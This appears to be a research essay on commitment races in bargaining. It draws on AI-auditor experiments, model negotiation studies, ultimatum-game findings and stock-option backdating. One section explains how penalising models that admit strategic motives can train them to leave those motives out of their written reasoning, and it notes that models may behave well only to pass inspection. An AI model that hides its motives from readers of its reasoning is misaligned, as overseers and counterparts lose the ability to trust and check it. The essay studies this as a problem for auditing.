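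Different models mostly agreed on what the documents meant. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. Fable's safety filters wrongly blocked eight cases, all involving Chivalry, so an older Claude model decided those. The disagreements were about borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counted as subsidising takers. This agreement is encouraging for using AI auditors to apply a rule like "yield only to independent commitments", which would be of little use if every auditor read it differently.

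When Mirror plays against itself, the documents do not determine the outcome. Each copy shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. The deciding model chose sharing. According to Glass, this is probably what the author of such a strategy intends, and it seems the natural reading. But an auditor that resolves gaps by assuming good intentions would be easy to exploit. For example, Bob could leave the reason for his $9 demand slightly vague and surround it with documents about careful budgeting.

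The game also gives players a strong reason to write clearly. With Glass's payoffs, a strategy loses about five times as much when another player misreads it and takes the money as when it shares but should have taken. Independent counterparts have a similar reason to be clear, since they stand to lose most of their $9 if Alice mistakes their commitment for a disguised one.

However, nobody in this game can lie about their strategy, because the model carries out whatever the document says. Glass acknowledges that outside the game, one would have to investigate a system that may be trying to look good under those tests. Even with an honest description of Bob's policy, Alice wouldn't know why he adopted it.

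### Agreements and rash commitments

Two other lines of work look at how models use commitments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models play a trading game on 80 small boards, each against a copy of itself. The two players, Red and Blue, cross a grid of coloured squares, and a player gives up a chip of the square's colour for each step. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue ones, and each also has two neutral chips. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every chip left over earns another 5.

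On 20 of the boards, both players can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs help and gets nothing without it. In one version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but can break the promise when payment is due.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate enforced contracts before the first move. Some contracts listed the squares for which each player would supply chips, and the game transferred the chips automatically. Others were in ordinary language, and a separate model read the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the contract covered a step. In a third kind, players promised each other some of the points they would earn by finishing, so Blue could reward Red for helping. The models did poorly on the unequal boards, but contracts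 could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

These results are evidence that language models can use binding agreements to their mutual benefit. They are less informative about commitment races, because a contract only takes effect if both players agree to it. Red can insist on a high price but cannot bind itself to it before Blue answers. The players are also copies of the same model, so the experiment does not test agents with different ideas of what is fair.

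The Center on Long-Term Risk is testing whether models make or recommend unilateral commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. DiGiovanni lists several failures to look for. A model might go along with a user's request for such a commitment, overlook a clearly available better arrangement, or misunderstand the other side's incentives. It might also make a high-stakes decision without looking into alternatives, even though it has the time and tools to do so.

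The plan is to start with simple conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to others, and then to more realistic simulated worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that it has posted a brief report on its first evaluations, but that a staff shortage is holding the work back. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes a workflow for the next steps and roughly outlines which behaviour is clearly bad. Clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and DiGiovanni is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones.

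The evaluations focus on clear mistakes because trying to change a model's general bargaining style could have large and harmful side effects. One simple remedy the group wants to try is giving models good material on safe Pareto improvements before they decide.

Alice could infer from a high failure rate that she will meet many AI counterparts that have made rash commitments, but not whether she should yield to them. A model that locks in a demand for $9 without taking the other side into account has made an independent commitment, even if a foolish one. Another model might lock in the same demand because it predicts that the other side will give way. Both would fail the evaluation, but Alice should yield only to the first.

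### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might reveal whether a commitment was made independently. If Bob's model wrote "she will probably give in, so I should demand $9", Alice would know that the commitment was responsive to her policy.

The private plans in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment revealed this kind of motive. However, the researchers had told the deceptive copies to describe their deception in the plan, and no opponent saw it. A model may not disclose such a motive if it expects its counterpart to read its reasoning, or if its training has rewarded it for passing inspection.

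If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking just as many without mentioning them. In the second case, its reasoning will look better although its behaviour hasn't improved.

An agent that refuses anyone who admits a strategic motive imposes a similar penalty. Suppose Bob's developers train his model on the results of its negotiations, and counterparts like Alice read its reasoning. The model gets $9 when it demands $9 and its reasoning mentions only budgets, but Alice refuses and it gets nothing whenever the reasoning mentions an expectation that she will yield. Training will then favour reasoning that leaves out the motive, even if the developers never intended any deception and the way the model chooses its demands doesn't change.

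An example with made-up figures shows how much this could matter. Half of the $9 demands Alice receives are independent, and their reasoning mentions no strategic motive. The other half are responsive, and their reasoning at first leaves out the motive 10% of the time. About 91% of the demands with no strategic motive in their reasoning are then independent, so Alice gains by yielding to them. If training raises the 10% to 40%, that share falls to about 71%, below the 80% she needs, so she does better to refuse.

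She could still use the reasoning to deter disguised commitments, since 40% is below the 5/9 at which a disguised demand for $9 becomes profitable. But this fails if Bob can read what his model wrote before he commits, as any origin check does when a counterpart can rehearse it.

Alice can't just stop penalising admissions, because the independence rule is meant to make her refuse responsive commitments. She might do better with reasoning that a model wrote before anyone used such reasoning to judge commitments, just as a company's routine records are better evidence than a single document it chose to timestamp. An auditor could also use transcripts only to estimate how often a developer's models commit strategically, and Alice could set her acceptance rate from that estimate. No single admission would then make Bob's model lose a deal. His developers would still prefer a low estimate, but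 there would be less pressure on each piece of reasoning.

When a model admits a strategic motive, that is stronger evidence than silence would be. A model has little to gain by falsely writing that it chose $9 because Alice would yield, at least if it knows that she refuses demands made for that reason. But an admission may not settle the matter, because Bob's model might mention that Alice usually yields and then demand $9 only because its instructions allow nothing less. Alice would have to find out whether expecting her to yield affected the demand.

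Researchers at Anthropic face a similar problem when they investigate why a model behaved badly. For example, they may want to know whether it failed to notice that a request was harmful, or noticed and went ahead anyway. They read the model's reasoning but treat it cautiously, since it may not reflect what caused the behaviour. They also consider what the model appeared to believe and which alternatives it had, and look at how its behaviour changes across similar runs or when they remove part of the setup.

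An auditor who reruns Bob's model could likewise use its reasoning to decide what to change. If the model wrote that Alice's company had given in to two earlier suppliers, the auditor could replace those records with ones in which the company refused. If the demand was still $9, the remark may have had no effect on it, or the model may have relied on something else that it didn't write down.

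## Evidence from people: bargaining experiments and backdated stock options

Experimenters can't rerun a person with an edited memory, but they can give different groups the same game with one detail changed and compare how the groups play. Many such experiments use the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. When the players are anonymous and meet only once, a responder who refuses gives up the money offered and gains no reputation in return.

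Yet Fehr and Schmidt (2000), in *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity*, report from hundreds of experiments that responders reject offers of less than 20% of the money with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, and larger offers less often. At those rates, a proposer who keeps $9 of $10 earns between $3.60 and $5.40 on average, compared with $5 for an even split that everyone accepts. Yudkowsky's lottery refuses a $9 demand slightly more than 44% of the time, which is within the same range of rejection rates. People therefore come fairly close to a policy that makes greedy demands unprofitable, although probably because some of them refuse and others accept, rather than because anyone chooses at random.

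### Low offers from people and from a random device

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared low offers from a person who stood to gain from them with low offers from a random device. People accepted low offers more often from the device. This is consistent with the independence rule, because a random device doesn't respond to anyone's policy.

But people may have accepted $1 from a random draw because they thought the procedure was fair, since it gave both players the same chance of the larger share. The rock with "$9" painted on it gives the other player no such chance. To find out whether people yield because refusing is pointless, an experimenter would need a device that always favours the same side.

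Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, let proposers choose between an 8:2 split in their own favour and one alternative, which differed from game to game. Responders rejected the 8:2 split more often when the alternative was an even split than when it was for the proposer to keep everything. Someone who cared only about how much each player received would reject the 8:2 split equally often in every game, so Falk and colleagues conclude that a dislike of unequal payoffs can't fully explain why people punish low offers.

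So people do give some weight to where a demand came from. But they consider what the proposer could have offered, whereas an agent following the independence rule considers what the proposer would have offered to someone known to refuse. Suppose Bob could split the money evenly but insists on $8 from everybody, even though he regularly loses deals this way. His demand is independent, so under the independence rule Alice should yield. The responders in this experiment would probably refuse him because he passed over a fair split.

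They might also be too lenient towards a clerk sent to demand $9, because the clerk can't make a better offer, like a proposer without a fair alternative.

In both experiments, responders could rely on the experimenter's account of where an offer came from or what else the proposer could have done, so they didn't have to check an offer's origin themselves. No one had a chance to fake it either.

### Whether proposers respond to the threat of refusal

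Other experiments provide more evidence about the people who make the demands. In the dictator game, the responder has to accept whatever the proposer decides. Comparing it with the ultimatum game comes close to the policy-change test from the formal definitions, with the responder's policy set to accepting everything. Fehr and Schmidt report that offers are substantially higher in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse.

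Proposers also seem to notice how much a refusal would cost them. In a version of the game by Suleiman, a refusal destroys only part of the money. If it destroys 80%, a proposer who asked for $9 out of $10 still gets $1.80, and the responder gets 20 cents. Proposers offer much more when a refusal destroys a larger share. In ordinary ultimatum games, the most common offer also tends to earn proposers the most on average, given how often responders refuse.

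Alice should therefore assume that an ultimatum from a person is at least partly responsive unless she has evidence to the contrary. But these comparisons apply to proposers as a group, so they don't show whether a particular proposer would have asked for less.

The results may not carry over to AI agents, either as proposers or as responders. People generally explain their refusals by saying the offer was unfair. If this sense of unfairness is hard to switch off, it works like a commitment to refuse, and proposers learn to expect it. An AI agent may have no such feeling, in which case its developers would have to give it a policy with the same effect. A proposer that could read the agent's code would also not need to guess how often it refuses.

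### Copying stubborn players

In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible players imitate those who cannot accept less than they have demanded. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*, tested this in the laboratory by adding stubborn players who never moved from their demands. Human subjects who were free to compromise imitated the stubborn players by opening with the same demand and then holding out.

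Some subjects instead opened with demands low enough to give the stubborn players what they wanted. Abreu and Sethi's evolutionary model also includes such accommodating players.

However, Embrey and colleagues also found that their subjects made aggressive demands more often and took longer to reach agreement than the model predicts. If Bob behaves like these subjects, Alice would probably lose more by waiting to see whether he backs down than the model predicts.

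The experiment is relevant to the independence rule because it confirms that people will imitate players who really are stubborn when they benefit from it. But the subjects could only pretend to be unable to compromise, so the experiment doesn't cover counterparts that really bind themselves and then lie about why.

The experimenters also knew where the stubbornness came from, because they had introduced it themselves. Embrey and colleagues think the model is most useful in settings like this, where the process behind stubborn play is well established. An agent that needs an origin check does not know what process produced its counterpart's stubbornness.

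### Why companies backdated stock options

Laboratory subjects rarely get the chance to forge a date. American companies had that chance for years, and many took it.

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company's shares cost $20 on 3 June and $30 on 1 July, when its board decides to grant the chief executive 100,000 options. If the company uses the true date, the executive gains only if the shares rise above $30. If it backdates the grant to 3 June, the executive gets the right to pay $20 for shares that are already worth $30, a total discount of $1 million.

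The company could have openly set the price at $20. But under the accounting rules of the time, it would have had to report the $10 difference on each share as an expense, and some of the options' value might have counted towards a limit on tax-deductible pay. Shareholders also dislike discounted options, and option plans usually limit how many of them a company can award.

These rules resembled Alice's. They treated an option more favourably if the company had set its price without hindsight, and the grant date was the evidence for that. Anyone who controlled the date could get the favourable treatment even if the price had been set with hindsight.

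*Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants* (Heron and Lie, 2006) describes a complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against the software company Peregrine Systems in 2003. According to the SEC, the company's option administrator looked back over the time between quarterly board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price, and declared it the grant date. The SEC alleged that Peregrine had understated its expenses by about $90 million as a result.

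### Detecting false dates from share prices

*On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) examined 5,977 awards to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Some companies made their awards at about the same time every year, which left them little choice of date. When the timing was irregular, share prices fell about 3% relative to a standard model's prediction in the 30 trading days before the award. They then rose about 2% in the next ten days and almost another 2% in the twenty after that. The pattern was much weaker for the regular awards.

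In 1997, David Yermack found that companies' shares did unusually well after executives were awarded stock options. He concluded that executives were using inside knowledge to arrange to receive options shortly before good news. On this account, the recorded award dates were real.

Lie noticed that the part of the price movement due to the overall stock market showed the same fall and rise. An executive may know that the company is about to announce good results, but is unlikely to know that the whole market will go up this week. Someone who picks the date a month later can see both the results and the market's rise. Unless executives could forecast the market over a few days, companies must have chosen at least some of the dates afterwards.

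This inference depends on how honest companies would choose their grant dates. Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues point out that researchers have assumed, sometimes without saying so, that an honest company picks its date at random. A company might instead prefer to grant options after its shares have fallen, which would produce part of the pattern without any false dates.

A change in the law made it possible to test this. Until August 2002, executives could often report a grant to the SEC as late as 45 days after the company's financial year ended. From 29 August 2002, they had to report it within two business days. The new deadline should have made little difference if companies had been choosing real grant dates cleverly, but if they had been backdating, it should have left them only a couple of days to choose from.

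Heron and Lie compared large companies before and after the change and found that the pattern shrank sharply. In the earlier period, the companies' shares lost 5.6% relative to the model's prediction in the 30 trading days before an irregular grant and gained 3.7% in the 30 days after it. In the later period, both figures were about 1%.

Greater scrutiny after Enron's collapse might explain some of this decline, but not why the pattern still varied with how long executives took to report a grant. The following figures cover 3,735 irregular grants made under the new deadline.

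| Time between the grant and the report | Share price, 30 trading days before | Share price, 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|
| One trading day or less | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Two trading days | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| Three trading days | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| More than three trading days | −3.1% | +7.3% |

Neither figure in the top row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Executives who reported immediately could not backdate, but they could still have timed their grants to follow a fall in the share price or precede good news. If such timing were common, it should have shown up in that row too.

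### How many grants had false dates

In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, Heron and Lie (2009) estimated this fraction using 39,888 grants from 1996 to 2005. For each grant, they compared the stock's return in the 20 trading days after the grant with its return in the 20 days before. Without manipulation, the return should be higher after the grant than before it in about half of the cases.

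Suppose a fraction p of grants are manipulated, and that the later period is always better for these. The later period is then worse for half of the remaining grants, so the share of grants for which it is worse is q = (1 − p)/2. Rearranging gives

p = 1 − 2q.

The later period was worse for about 43.2% of the grants, which gives an estimate of 13.6%. When Heron and Lie replaced the grant dates with random dates for the same companies, the later period was better 48% of the time. Assuming an even split is therefore about right and, if anything, makes the estimate too low.

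The estimate covers any kind of manipulation, but most of the manipulation seems to be backdating, since the same method gives only 0.3% for grants that executives reported within a day. About 29% of the 7,774 companies in the sample manipulated at least one grant.

Companies had the most to gain from backdating irregular grants priced at the market price on the stated date, which made up about half of the sample. The table below gives the estimates for these grants. The last column assumes that Alice receives demands for $9 dated before anyone knew her policy, that the same proportion p of those dates are false, and that all the other demands are independent. Under the earlier figures for correct and mistaken decisions, believing every date gains her an average of (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p dollars compared with never yielding.

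| Grants | Estimated share manipulated | Alice's average gain from believing every date |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two-day deadline | 23.0% | −$0.15 |
| After the deadline took effect | 10.0% | $0.50 |
| – reported on time | 7.0% | $0.65 |
| – reported late | 19.9% | Almost nothing |

So a modest amount of backdating would make old dates worthless to Alice, and a simple reporting rule could restore most of their value. But the percentages are weak evidence about AI agents. Companies lied about dates when hardly anybody was checking them, and Heron and Lie suspect that confusion about whether backdating was legal also encouraged it. A counterpart that expected Alice to examine its dates might lie less often, or more carefully.

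The effect of the incentive may apply to AI agents better than the rate itself does. Before the deadline, the estimated share was 13.6% at companies with the most stable share prices and 29.0% at those with the most volatile, where picking the right day was worth more. If AI agents behave similarly, Alice should trust dates least in the disputes where she has the most to lose.

### What the reporting deadline changed

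The deadline worked as a crude timestamp. A report to the SEC proved that the grant existed by the day the SEC received it, so a company that reported on time could backdate a grant by no more than two days. This made backdating rarer and less profitable. At large companies, the unusual rise in the share price on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%.

However, two days was long enough for some companies to manipulate grants. Using only the price changes in the two days on either side, Heron and Lie estimate that 11.8% of the grants executives reported exactly two days afterwards were manipulated. A two-day window would offer Alice almost no protection against an AI counterpart that can bind itself within minutes.

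The other weakness was that executives could miss the deadline. They reported about 23% of these grants late, and late reports account for nearly half of the estimated manipulation for the period. Late reporters manipulated about as often as companies in general had before the reform.

Alice could make backdating useless by dating each commitment from the first moment an outsider could confirm it. But she would then refuse some honest counterparts who keep poor records. Roughly four out of five option grants reported late appear to have been honest, and smaller and younger companies were more likely to report late, perhaps because they were less well organised.

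Auditors might not help much either. They are supposed to examine board minutes and similar documents, yet all five of the largest auditing firms had clients that appear to have manipulated grants. An auditor who checks whether a company's documents agree can miss a date that the company has falsified in all of them.

Making dates harder to fake didn't stop executives from benefiting from the timing of their option grants. *Stock Option Grants* finds that investors could earn unusual returns of 6% in the 30 days after an executive's grant before the 2002 reform, 2.4% after it, and 1.2% under the stricter disclosure rules of 2006. Some of the remaining returns may have come from companies that chose a real date shortly before good news, much as Bob can mislead Alice with a true date.

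### From an overall rate to a single case

Lie thought backdating was hard, if not impossible, to prove in an individual case. An outsider doesn't know how far back a company looked when it chose a date. A careful company can also pick the day with the second-lowest price, which looks less suspicious and costs the executive little.

A company that makes many grants is easier to catch. Suppose five grants in a row each fall on the day with the lowest share price in a month of 21 trading days. If the company had picked its dates at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 21⁵, or about one in four million. The chance that all five would fall on one of the two lowest days would still be only about one in 128,000. A company that preferred to grant options after its share price fell could hit the lowest day more often without backdating, but probably not often enough to explain five in a row.

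Bob may make only one demand of Alice, and a single date proves very little about whether he backdated his commitment, even if the date is convenient for him. She could ask to see his commitments to other counterparts. If he has made few, or keeps them private, she can rely only on the overall rate of false dates when deciding how often to accept demands like his.

### Applying the same test to commitments

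Backdated options were detectable because share prices are public, so anyone could check whether companies had chosen profitable dates too often. Commitments have no market price to check their dates against, but their terms can match information that nobody had on the claimed date, and researchers could look for such matches in much the same way.

Suppose developers release 1,000 negotiating agents on the same day and decide by a random draw which half will yield to old commitments and which half will refuse. Counterparts then present commitments to demand $9, all dated to the week before the draw. If the dates are real and the counterparts present all their commitments, about half of the demands should go to agents that yield. If 57% do, then q is 43%, and the formula for stock options implies that about 14% of the commitments were backdated or selectively presented.

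A counterpart could seal a demand before the draw and open it only for agents that turn out to yield. Unlike a timestamp, this test would also detect that strategy, because opened demands would be too common among those agents.

Without the random draw, an imbalance could also come from accurate predictions or a shared background. But even with the draw, some counterparts might have committed because they knew the odds. They would make the same demand of every agent, so the test would count their commitments as genuine.
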